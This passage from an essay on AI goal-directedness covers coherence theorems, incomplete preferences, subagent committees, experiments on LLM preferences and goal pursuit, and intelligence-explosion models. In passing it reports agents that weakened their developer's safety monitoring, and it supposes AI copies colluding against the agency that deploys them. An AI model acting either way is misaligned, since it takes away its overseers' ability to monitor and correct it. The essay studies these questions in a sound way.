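In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion could be true of anything. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever movement the robot makes next, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other movement. The robot maximises this function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also says that consistency in this sense is compatible with any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

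The same method can make the taxi passenger's choices consistent. Perhaps she wanted to be in Berkeley at one o'clock, in San Jose at two and in San Francisco at three, and paid $90 for that tour. *Post-AGI Economies* makes a related point about AI systems whose choices fit different preferences in different settings. One can often write a single set of preferences for such a system by making the setting part of each option, but this doesn't let anyone predict its preferences in a new setting.

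Shah's construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories. If the passenger cares only about where she ends up and how much money she has left, the circuit is a waste. But the theorem does not require an agent to care only about final states, and many sensible goals, such as keeping promises, also depend on what happened earlier.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it overlooks how systems usefully modelled as maximising utility will tend to look goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function is only a list of its movements, so it is no more informative than attributing desires to Dennett's lectern. A chess player's goal, "win the game", is much shorter and helps to predict thousands of different moves. Predicting that advanced AI will have a simple utility function about the state of the world would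 therefore be informative, but the prediction needs evidence about AI, since the theorem allows utility functions of any complexity.

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that consistency can push systems towards goals even if it doesn't guarantee them. This is plausible for a system that already cares about some outcomes. Suppose an AI usually tries to reduce disease but has a few habits that undo its work. It would have reason to remove those habits, and would become more single-minded by doing so. Shah accepts that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but he objects that this assumes the goal-directedness the argument was supposed to establish.

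### Options an agent cannot rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a separate problem in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He checked the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found that none proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Choices fit expected utility exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms | Any link between the axioms and avoiding losses |
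| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link between its axioms and avoiding losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell a guaranteed loss to an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences |

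Thornley argues that money-pump arguments fail to establish completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it lacks a preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them. Improving one option slightly shows the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it contains $11 instead. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

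Suppose the health agency's AI has to choose between three programmes:

- A prevents 1,000 cases of blindness.
- A− prevents 990 cases of blindness.
- B prevents 100 deaths.

Suppose an AI prefers option A, which prevents a certain number of cases of blindness, to option A−, which prevents ten fewer. It has no preference between either of these and option B, which prevents a certain number of deaths. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A−, but A needs a higher utility than A−.

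The AI starts with A. Someone offers to exchange A for B, and then B for A−. Since the AI has no preference between the options in either exchange, it might accept both offers and prevent 990 cases of blindness when it could have prevented 1,000. It can avoid this by following a policy Thornley suggests, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the AI would refuse A− and keep B. It doesn't regard B as worse than A, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

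He shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent that planned this far ahead would not have given up A if everything it could get afterwards was worse.

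Completeness also matters because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it. The argument for continuity has a further problem, because an agent can violate that axiom without suffering a guaranteed loss. Such an agent might, perhaps unwisely, pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of some catastrophe, and pay the same cent if the risk were a thousand times smaller. The taxi passenger's preferences are still a problem, because she actually prefers each ride to staying where she is.

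Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that preferential gaps are very common in ordinary life and that standard decision theory gives no guidance to people who have them. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, and proposes a rule for choosing without them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends this kind of rule to sequences of choices. It derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

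Critics suspect that such rules end up completing the agent's preferences anyway. After giving up A for B, the AI must refuse every programme that prevents fewer than 1,000 cases of blindness. Anyone who saw only its later choices would conclude that it preferred B to all those programmes. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the proposed rule just moves this whole process to the start. Thornley replies that an agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a very wide range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

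Even if the critics are right, the AI's final goals would depend on which offers came first. Two copies of the AI could start with the same preferences, receive different offers, and end up with one committed to preventing deaths and the other to preventing blindness. Pressure to be consistent would have made each copy more single-minded, but it would also have made their goals different.

### A committee with vetoes

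An agent with preferential gaps behaves much like a committee. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth considers an agent that likes both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza and always keeps whichever it has. He explains this with two subagents, one that cares only about pepperoni and one that cares only about mushrooms. Each can veto any change, so the agent never swaps one topping for the other. But neither subagent objects to adding a topping to a plain pizza.

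The AI that chooses between health programmes could work the same way, with one member counting cases of blindness and the other counting deaths. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. If the committee starts with A, the blindness member vetoes the exchange for B, so the money pump never starts. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006), a paper in mathematical statistics, contains a similar result, in which a set of expected utilities replaces a single one when preferences are incomplete.

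Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market in which some traders want wheat and others want copper. The market as a whole will give up much more copper for a ton of wheat if the wheat traders have grown rich than if the copper traders have. Its "preferences" therefore depend on how wealth came to be divided among the traders, and no single utility function over wheat and copper describes them. Yet a well-functioning market is very hard to exploit.

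A system can therefore be unexploitable without having one utility function. This matters for the unity claim as well as the agency claim. Even very strong pressure to avoid exploitation could produce a committee instead of a single decision-maker. In the market of vaccine services, one service might be able to veto anything that reduced safety, and another anything that caused delay. Nobody could trick them into giving up both safety and speed for nothing. But someone who modelled the pair as one agent with a fixed trade-off between safety and speed would often predict their choices wrongly, because those choices would depend on which plan they started with.

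But the vetoes can also block improvements. Suppose that after exchanging A for B, the health committee could exchange B for A+, a programme that prevents 1,010 cases of blindness. Taking both steps would prevent ten more cases and leave no one worse off. But if the blindness member considers only the current offer, it will veto the first exchange, and the committee will be left with A.

### Whether the committee would merge

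Wentworth later changed his mind because of this kind of missed opportunity. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Soares with persuading him that committees have a reason to complete their preferences. Their example is about two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza and can each veto any exchange. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
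|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, John vetoes exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. They could make a contract to give up these vetoes. The pair would then rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third, and would act as one agent with one utility function.

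Suppose that over 100 evenings without a contract they eat mushroom 40 times, pepperoni 30 times and anchovy 30 times. John's total utility is 200 and David's is 190. If the contract turns ten mushroom evenings into anchovy and ten anchovy evenings into pepperoni, they eat mushroom 30 times, pepperoni 40 times and anchovy still 30 times. John's total rises to 210 and David's to 200. If one kind of exchange comes up more often than the other, they can balance the contract by lottery. For example, if David has 20 chances to give up anchovy and John has only ten to accept it, David could agree to a coin toss that decides whether he keeps his veto, so that on average the contract still leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged.

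This is a good argument that a committee can gain by becoming a single agent. It is directly relevant to the claim that capable collectives will become unified, because members who start with different goals could end up serving one shared ranking. The copies that bid for rival vaccine manufacturers could also make such a contract, at the health agency's expense.

However, the contract has to be possible. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members can bind themselves, that negotiations don't break down, and that everyone has the same beliefs about future offers. They acknowledge that members with different beliefs might not find a contract that suits them all, although bets or insurance could sometimes help. They also note that most economists think real markets can't be summed up as a single agent, and suggest that anyone who could arrange the missing contracts should be able to profit.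 Centuries of finance have not removed these differences, which suggests that the obstacles are serious, at least for people. AI systems that could inspect one another's code might find it much easier to make binding agreements.

Thornley also objects that John and David plan far enough ahead to sign a contract but, oddly, don't plan their exchanges. If they did, they could accept anchovy tonight and exchange it for pepperoni tomorrow without a contract. Wentworth replies that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that they can use probabilities. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, John and David can treat accepting the anchovy as a gamble and reject it only if some other plan is better for both of them.

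Thornley's reply shows that a far-sighted agent can avoid dominated strategies while leaving its preferences incomplete. But he concedes that such an agent may have no reason to keep them incomplete. Unlike the pi agent, which resists a new goal, an agent with no preference between two options can acquire a preference without later doing anything it now considers worse. Later training or a convenient bargain could therefore remove a preferential gap without the agent resisting.

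### What consistency costs

Adam Bales asked in 2023 whether avoiding exploitation would be worth the trouble for an AI. A money pump does no harm unless someone uses it, and to do that a rival has to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. Most exploitation in real life works differently. Fraudsters give their victims false information, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and powerful countries threaten weaker ones. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still be exploited in all these ways.

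Consistency also takes effort. If a programme has 30 features, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion possible programmes, and an agent that compared every pair would need over 500 million billion comparisons. A utility function avoids these comparisons by giving each programme one number, but finding the right numbers for options this complex may still be too much work. Developers might do better to spend that effort teaching the AI to recognise fraud.

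An inconsistent AI may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to change at least one of these preferences. If it reverses the preference for C over A, its successor will give up resources to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as a change for the worse.

Bales offers company boards as evidence that inconsistency can be tolerable. Even if each director has consistent preferences, a board that decides by majority vote can prefer plan X to plan Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards use majority voting even though their companies face fierce competition. Nonhuman animals also seem to be more consistent than people in some respects, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater consistency.

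The comparison with boards is less reassuring for a superintelligence that deals with other advanced AI systems, because a rival could test its preferences thousands of times a minute and exploit any circular preferences it found. But a simple safeguard might be enough. The taxi passenger could keep her odd preferences and adopt a rule against paying to return to the same place, just as Thornley's agent refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a real danger. He doesn't expect the pressure to make an AI's preferences consistent in every situation.

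### Where the preferences come from

Yudkowsky replies to Shah that training rules out most of the strange utility functions. If developers score a system by its results at the end of a long task, they will mark down anything that wastes money or time, including a system that likes going round in circles. After many rounds of training, the system's choices should be consistent and lead to results.

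This reply claims both that developers will train AI to bring about outcomes and that a system good at doing so will choose consistently. The decision theory supports only the second claim. In the debate over Shah's essay, one participant illustrated the difference with a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much pretend money they end up with and only want the prices to be their favourite funny numbers. They leave many easy profits untaken but still get what they want. Another participant answered that those pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to the ones who traded carefully. That is true if pupils need money to keep trading, but this condition is again a fact about the market, not about the logic of preferences.

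Yudkowsky's reply is strong, because developers do train AI for outcomes. But training rewards consistency only as the score measures it, and only within the tasks that developers set. An AI could learn never to waste money when bidding for one vaccine manufacturer, and learn the same when bidding for its rival. Its choices would be consistent within each job but would not serve a single goal across both. How consistent AI models are from one task to another is a question for experiments.

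A system may also have no preferences to make consistent. The vaccine predictor's probabilities can follow every rule that the Dutch book arguments support without the predictor preferring one future to another. Shah imagines a similar machine that can work out how each possible action would change the world but doesn't use this knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, and he thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but his reasons concern what people want from AI and how they train it. The theorems constrain the preferences an agent already has, so they don't show that an intelligent system must have any.

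## Experiments on goals in current AI systems

Researchers have started to test AI models for preferences and goals, but their experiments measure different things. A model might say every time it is asked that it wants less poverty, yet never act to reduce it. It might also work hard at an assigned task but drop it as soon as the assignment changes.

### Choices that fit a utility function

The best-known evidence of consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and with the outcomes in both orders.

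Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they gave each outcome a spread of utilities with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The predicted chance that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

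Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the taxi passenger's, whereas a model that chose between each pair at random would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. The values larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. The models therefore seem to represent something like how good an outcome is.

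This is strong evidence that the models choose between descriptions as if they had preferences, but weak evidence that they act to bring about any outcome. The closest test of behaviour used open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, but these were still only answers to hypothetical questions.

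One result suggests inconsistency over time. When models chose between $1,000 now and another sum later, the choices of larger models fitted "hyperbolic" discounting better. One such rule divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until payment. Under this rule, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,500 in six months, which is valued at about $938. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,500 is worth more, at about $536 compared with $455. A model that followed the rule would plan to wait for the larger sum, then switch to the smaller one when it became available.

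Larger models were also more averse to a future reversal of their strong preferences. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but the models had no way to prevent a reversal, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models resist such changes. Retraining a small Llama model raised its agreement with the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

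### How the question affects the answer

*Utility Engineering* fitted utilities to GPT-4o's answers and derived "exchange rates" between lives, which implied that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison for the same countries with two answer scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared again on a four-point scale that forced the model to favour one side, but the countries' scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

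The forced choice may have created the hierarchy, or it may have exposed a bias that a neutral answer can conceal. Mazeika and colleagues favour the second explanation, and note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one nationality over another if asked directly. Either way, a preference that largely disappears when the model can decline to choose is poor evidence of a goal it would act on.

The wording of the question also affects the results. The original question was which state of the world the model would prefer, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news rather than as a decision about whom to save. In an informal rerun with the published code, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions were much weaker when the question stated who would die under each option. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore not a fixed ratio that GPT-4o would apply in a real emergency.

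Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. This does not contradict the critics, because adding a neutral option or stating explicitly that someone dies changes what the question is about, while a typing error does not.

The order of the options also affects some answers. When GPT-4o has no strong preference, it tends to choose "A" whichever outcome that is, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose "B". Averaging over both orders turns this tendency into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. The averaged answers fit a utility function better, but a 50–50 split could also come from a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes, which the formula can conceal. If programmes A and A− have average utilities of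 1.0 and 0.8 with little spread, and B has an average of 0.9 with a very large spread, the formula can predict that the model nearly always prefers A to A− but splits almost evenly between B and either of them. A preferential gap would produce the same pattern, so a good fit does not show that a model's preferences are complete.

The preferences a model usually expresses may belong to the assistant character rather than to the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues asked a language model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One set of weights can therefore produce very different utility functions, as the simulator account would predict.

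As different companies' models became more capable, their utilities (how they rank outcomes) became more alike, probably because the models learn from much the same text. Similar utilities would not necessarily unite them, because many of the outcomes are about "you", meaning the model being asked, so models that rank them alike could still be rivals.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

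If a model wanted the outcomes it ranks highly, it should try harder when more effort would bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the preference questions and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, which supports the earlier finding that models' preferences are consistent.

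They then told the models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, report on a technical failure, or translation from Chinese. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a nationality the model had ranked high or low. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. In the table, 50 per cent means the difference between the prompts had no effect.

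| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2 per cent |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8 per cent |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2 per cent |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5 per cent |

Even with 8,400 comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman's first result is indistinguishable from chance. Wider gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The models did no better work when they had the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. A direct appeal did improve their work, so they had not already been doing their best.

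The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the promise, even if they treated the sponsor as fictional. That reaction may result from training against harmful requests, and it shows little about the models' goals.

Models' indifference to the prize may also come from being trained to work equally well for everyone, much as a conscientious translator does not translate better for a charity she likes. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference could therefore influence what a model recommends without making it work harder.

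Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a model has its own goals, because it keeps the assignment fixed and changes only the outcome the model would bring about. It gives good reason not to infer such goals from consistent answers. It doesn't show that the models have no goals, since they may have some that nobody asked about. Zhou and Ackerman also could not afford to test the latest frontier models.

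### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They measured goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model uses its full capabilities, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

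In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent. Averaging 25 measurements of a 10-centimetre block would reduce the typical error from 1 centimetre to 0.2. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully. The score is the actual tower's extra height over the random average, divided by the simulated tower's extra height. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated tower is 17 and the actual one is 16.5, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

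To test goal-directedness, researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. Most didn't use their full abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

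The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, including one in which the system sometimes replaced a model's move with a random one or interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly stable trait of a model, but here it describes how the model pursues goals that other people set. Everitt and colleagues say they did not test for goals that came from training. Such goals could explain the low scores, because developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly. Most of the tasks also involved five blocks or fewer, and the models are now well over a year old.

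An agent can also pursue an assignment too far. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

### A goal on a map

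In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model. They gave it text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the goal's location rather than following a habit such as moving right.

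The model also handled instrumental goals well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

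An agent that cared only about the goal square would have no reason to favour the key. Keys are usually worth collecting in games, so the model may have learned to go towards them. This is a small example of the trained habits that Yudkowsky and Soares expect on a larger scale. But the habit was weak, since the model reached the goal in almost 99 per cent of runs in the maze without a door.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs called probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the overall layout and more about the next move. The model's moves were broadly consistent with its internal map, so a wrong turn may come from an error in the map about where the goal is rather than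 a failure to pursue the goal.

This is evidence that the model represents a goal, but the goal was again assigned. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Sen Sharma and colleagues' transplants between programs are better evidence that the model uses the information, since they changed what it did.

### Systematic and random errors

A system with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while a system with no stable goal should fail in many different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how more capable AI is likely to go wrong. They divided a model's error into two parts:

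error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right dose of a vaccine is 50 micrograms, and three models each alternate between two answers.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
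|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 and 61 | 60 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 per cent |
| Second | 40 and 60 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 per cent |
| Third | 49 and 55 | 52 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69 per cent |

The first two models are about equally inaccurate, but the first consistently recommends too much, while the second is erratic. The third is far more accurate than the first, yet a much larger share of its error is random. A rise in error-incoherence therefore does not mean a model is getting worse.

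Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. As the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain this result. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones also had a larger share of random error, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

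As Qwen3 models grew larger, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

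Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only for tasks like the ones they used. They compared models' answers with an answer key, so they tested how reliably a model achieves an assigned goal. Both consistent and inconsistent errors may come from ignorance. A student who gives the same wrong date in every exam has a false belief, not a secret aim. Inconsistent behaviour doesn't rule out a stable goal either, since a burglar who tries a different window every night still wants to get in.

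Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini divided the variance by the number of answers and did not change the bias. If the third model in the table averaged nine independent answers, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 69 to 20 per cent, so most of the remaining error would be systematic. A health agency could use averaging to estimate a dose, but not to correct errors in giving a patient the first dose, which can be done only once.

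### What follows for much stronger systems

If the trend in *Utility Engineering* continues, much stronger systems will probably give very consistent answers about what they prefer. Given Zhou and Ackerman's results, that consistency alone would not show that those systems will act to bring about the outcomes they prefer. To find out, evaluators would have to give a system real opportunities to act on its preferences and see whether it took them.

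The trend towards random errors is harder to project. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a systematic error of 0.1, always in the same direction. If the system corrects neither, the variance after *n* steps is *n*, and the squared bias is 0.01 × *n*². After 10 steps these are 10 and 1, so the errors look mostly random. After 100 steps they are equal, and after 1,000 steps the squared bias is ten times the variance. A systematic error too small to detect in a short test might therefore dominate in a project that lasts months. Real systems notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is not a forecast, but it shows how a trend in short tasks could reverse in long ones.

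Hägele and colleagues raise a related concern. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective was much the same as the intended one. If developers reward something slightly different from what they want, greater ability should reduce other errors but not those caused by this difference. A very capable system might then pursue the wrong thing very consistently. This possibility fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectations better than the paper's main result does.

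The experiments also provide little evidence about unity, because they mostly measured single instances working alone. Thousands of individually erratic instances could still produce a steady result together, especially if they check each other's work, just as averaging makes o4-mini more consistent.

The gap between the evidence and superintelligence is even wider for goals of a system's own. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* concerns systems that robustly store preferred states and pursue them across contexts. The maze study found a stored goal in one context, and the preference studies found stable rankings across many questions but did not show that the models pursued what they preferred. Soares's argument concerns systems that complete very long tasks, and none of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a ten-year research programme. The failure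 to find such goals in current models is therefore only weak evidence that much stronger models would lack them. A positive finding would count for more. Suppose a model that had spent months working on vaccines kept diverting effort to them after its operators reassigned it to bridge design, and its work on bridges suffered as a result. That would be good evidence that long tasks can leave a system with a goal of its own.

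## Self-organisation and the origin of an AI's goals

Long tasks are one possible source of an AI's goals. The popular picture of superintelligence suggests another, in which the AI acquires goals as it organises itself. But "self-organising" can mean either recursive self-improvement or order that arises without a central controller. The second is the usual meaning in biology and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

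### Growth that speeds up and growth that stalls

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with a stricter idea, that self-improvement is recursive only if it expands the capacity to improve. An AI that rewrites its own code and gets better at designing vaccines has improved itself, but the process compounds only if it also gets better at designing AI.

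Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the speed of this process as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design work, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose an AI with intelligence *I* does *I* units of design work a month without help. The table shows how long each doubling of its intelligence would take.

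| Recalcitrance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as the AI improves (10/*I*) | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.25 months |
| Stays the same (10) | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Rises steeply (10 × *I*²) | 15 months | 60 months | 240 months |

If recalcitrance falls, intelligence becomes infinite after ten months. If it rises steeply, the third doubling takes 20 years, even though the AI is doing more design work than ever.

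In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises a model in which Bostrom used falling recalcitrance. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence, and treats the result as a sign that the model must stop applying before then.

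### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks the claim that such growth will happen is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often slows down. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also slow everything else. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance at chess, weather prediction and protein folding has improved at best linearly.

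The dispute over recalcitrance is largely about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom supposed that AI capacity would double every 18 months with roughly constant human effort, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

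This correction matters less than it seems to. Chips that double in capacity every two years for 43 years become about three million times as powerful. Recalcitrance measures the effort per unit of capacity, and even if each doubling takes 18 times as much effort by the end, that figure has fallen more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, growth could still accelerate. Thorstad's case depends more on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He points out that if the two grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

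That claim is hard to test because it depends on the scale used. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly by rating and exponentially by odds. An explosion depends on how much faster a better AI can design the next one, and neither scale measures that.

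Genewein and colleagues answer the problem of scarce ideas more directly. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could probably run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also find that automation can offset diminishing returns to research.

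Suppose twice as many AI researchers get 1.6 times as much done, and each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the last. Every doubling lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the next one would take longer. Progress can therefore speed up while ideas become harder to find, but only if the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty. They also have to wait for experiments that more researchers can't speed up, such as chemical reactions.

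### How short each round can get

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this waiting matters because growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each round of improvement approaches zero quickly enough. The paper takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about AI self-improvement in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years. AI researchers running on the faster computers then need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

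But suppose no round can take less than three months, because engineers need that long to train a model or make new chips. The rounds would last two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. Infinite growth would be impossible, yet computers would still become 16 times faster every year.

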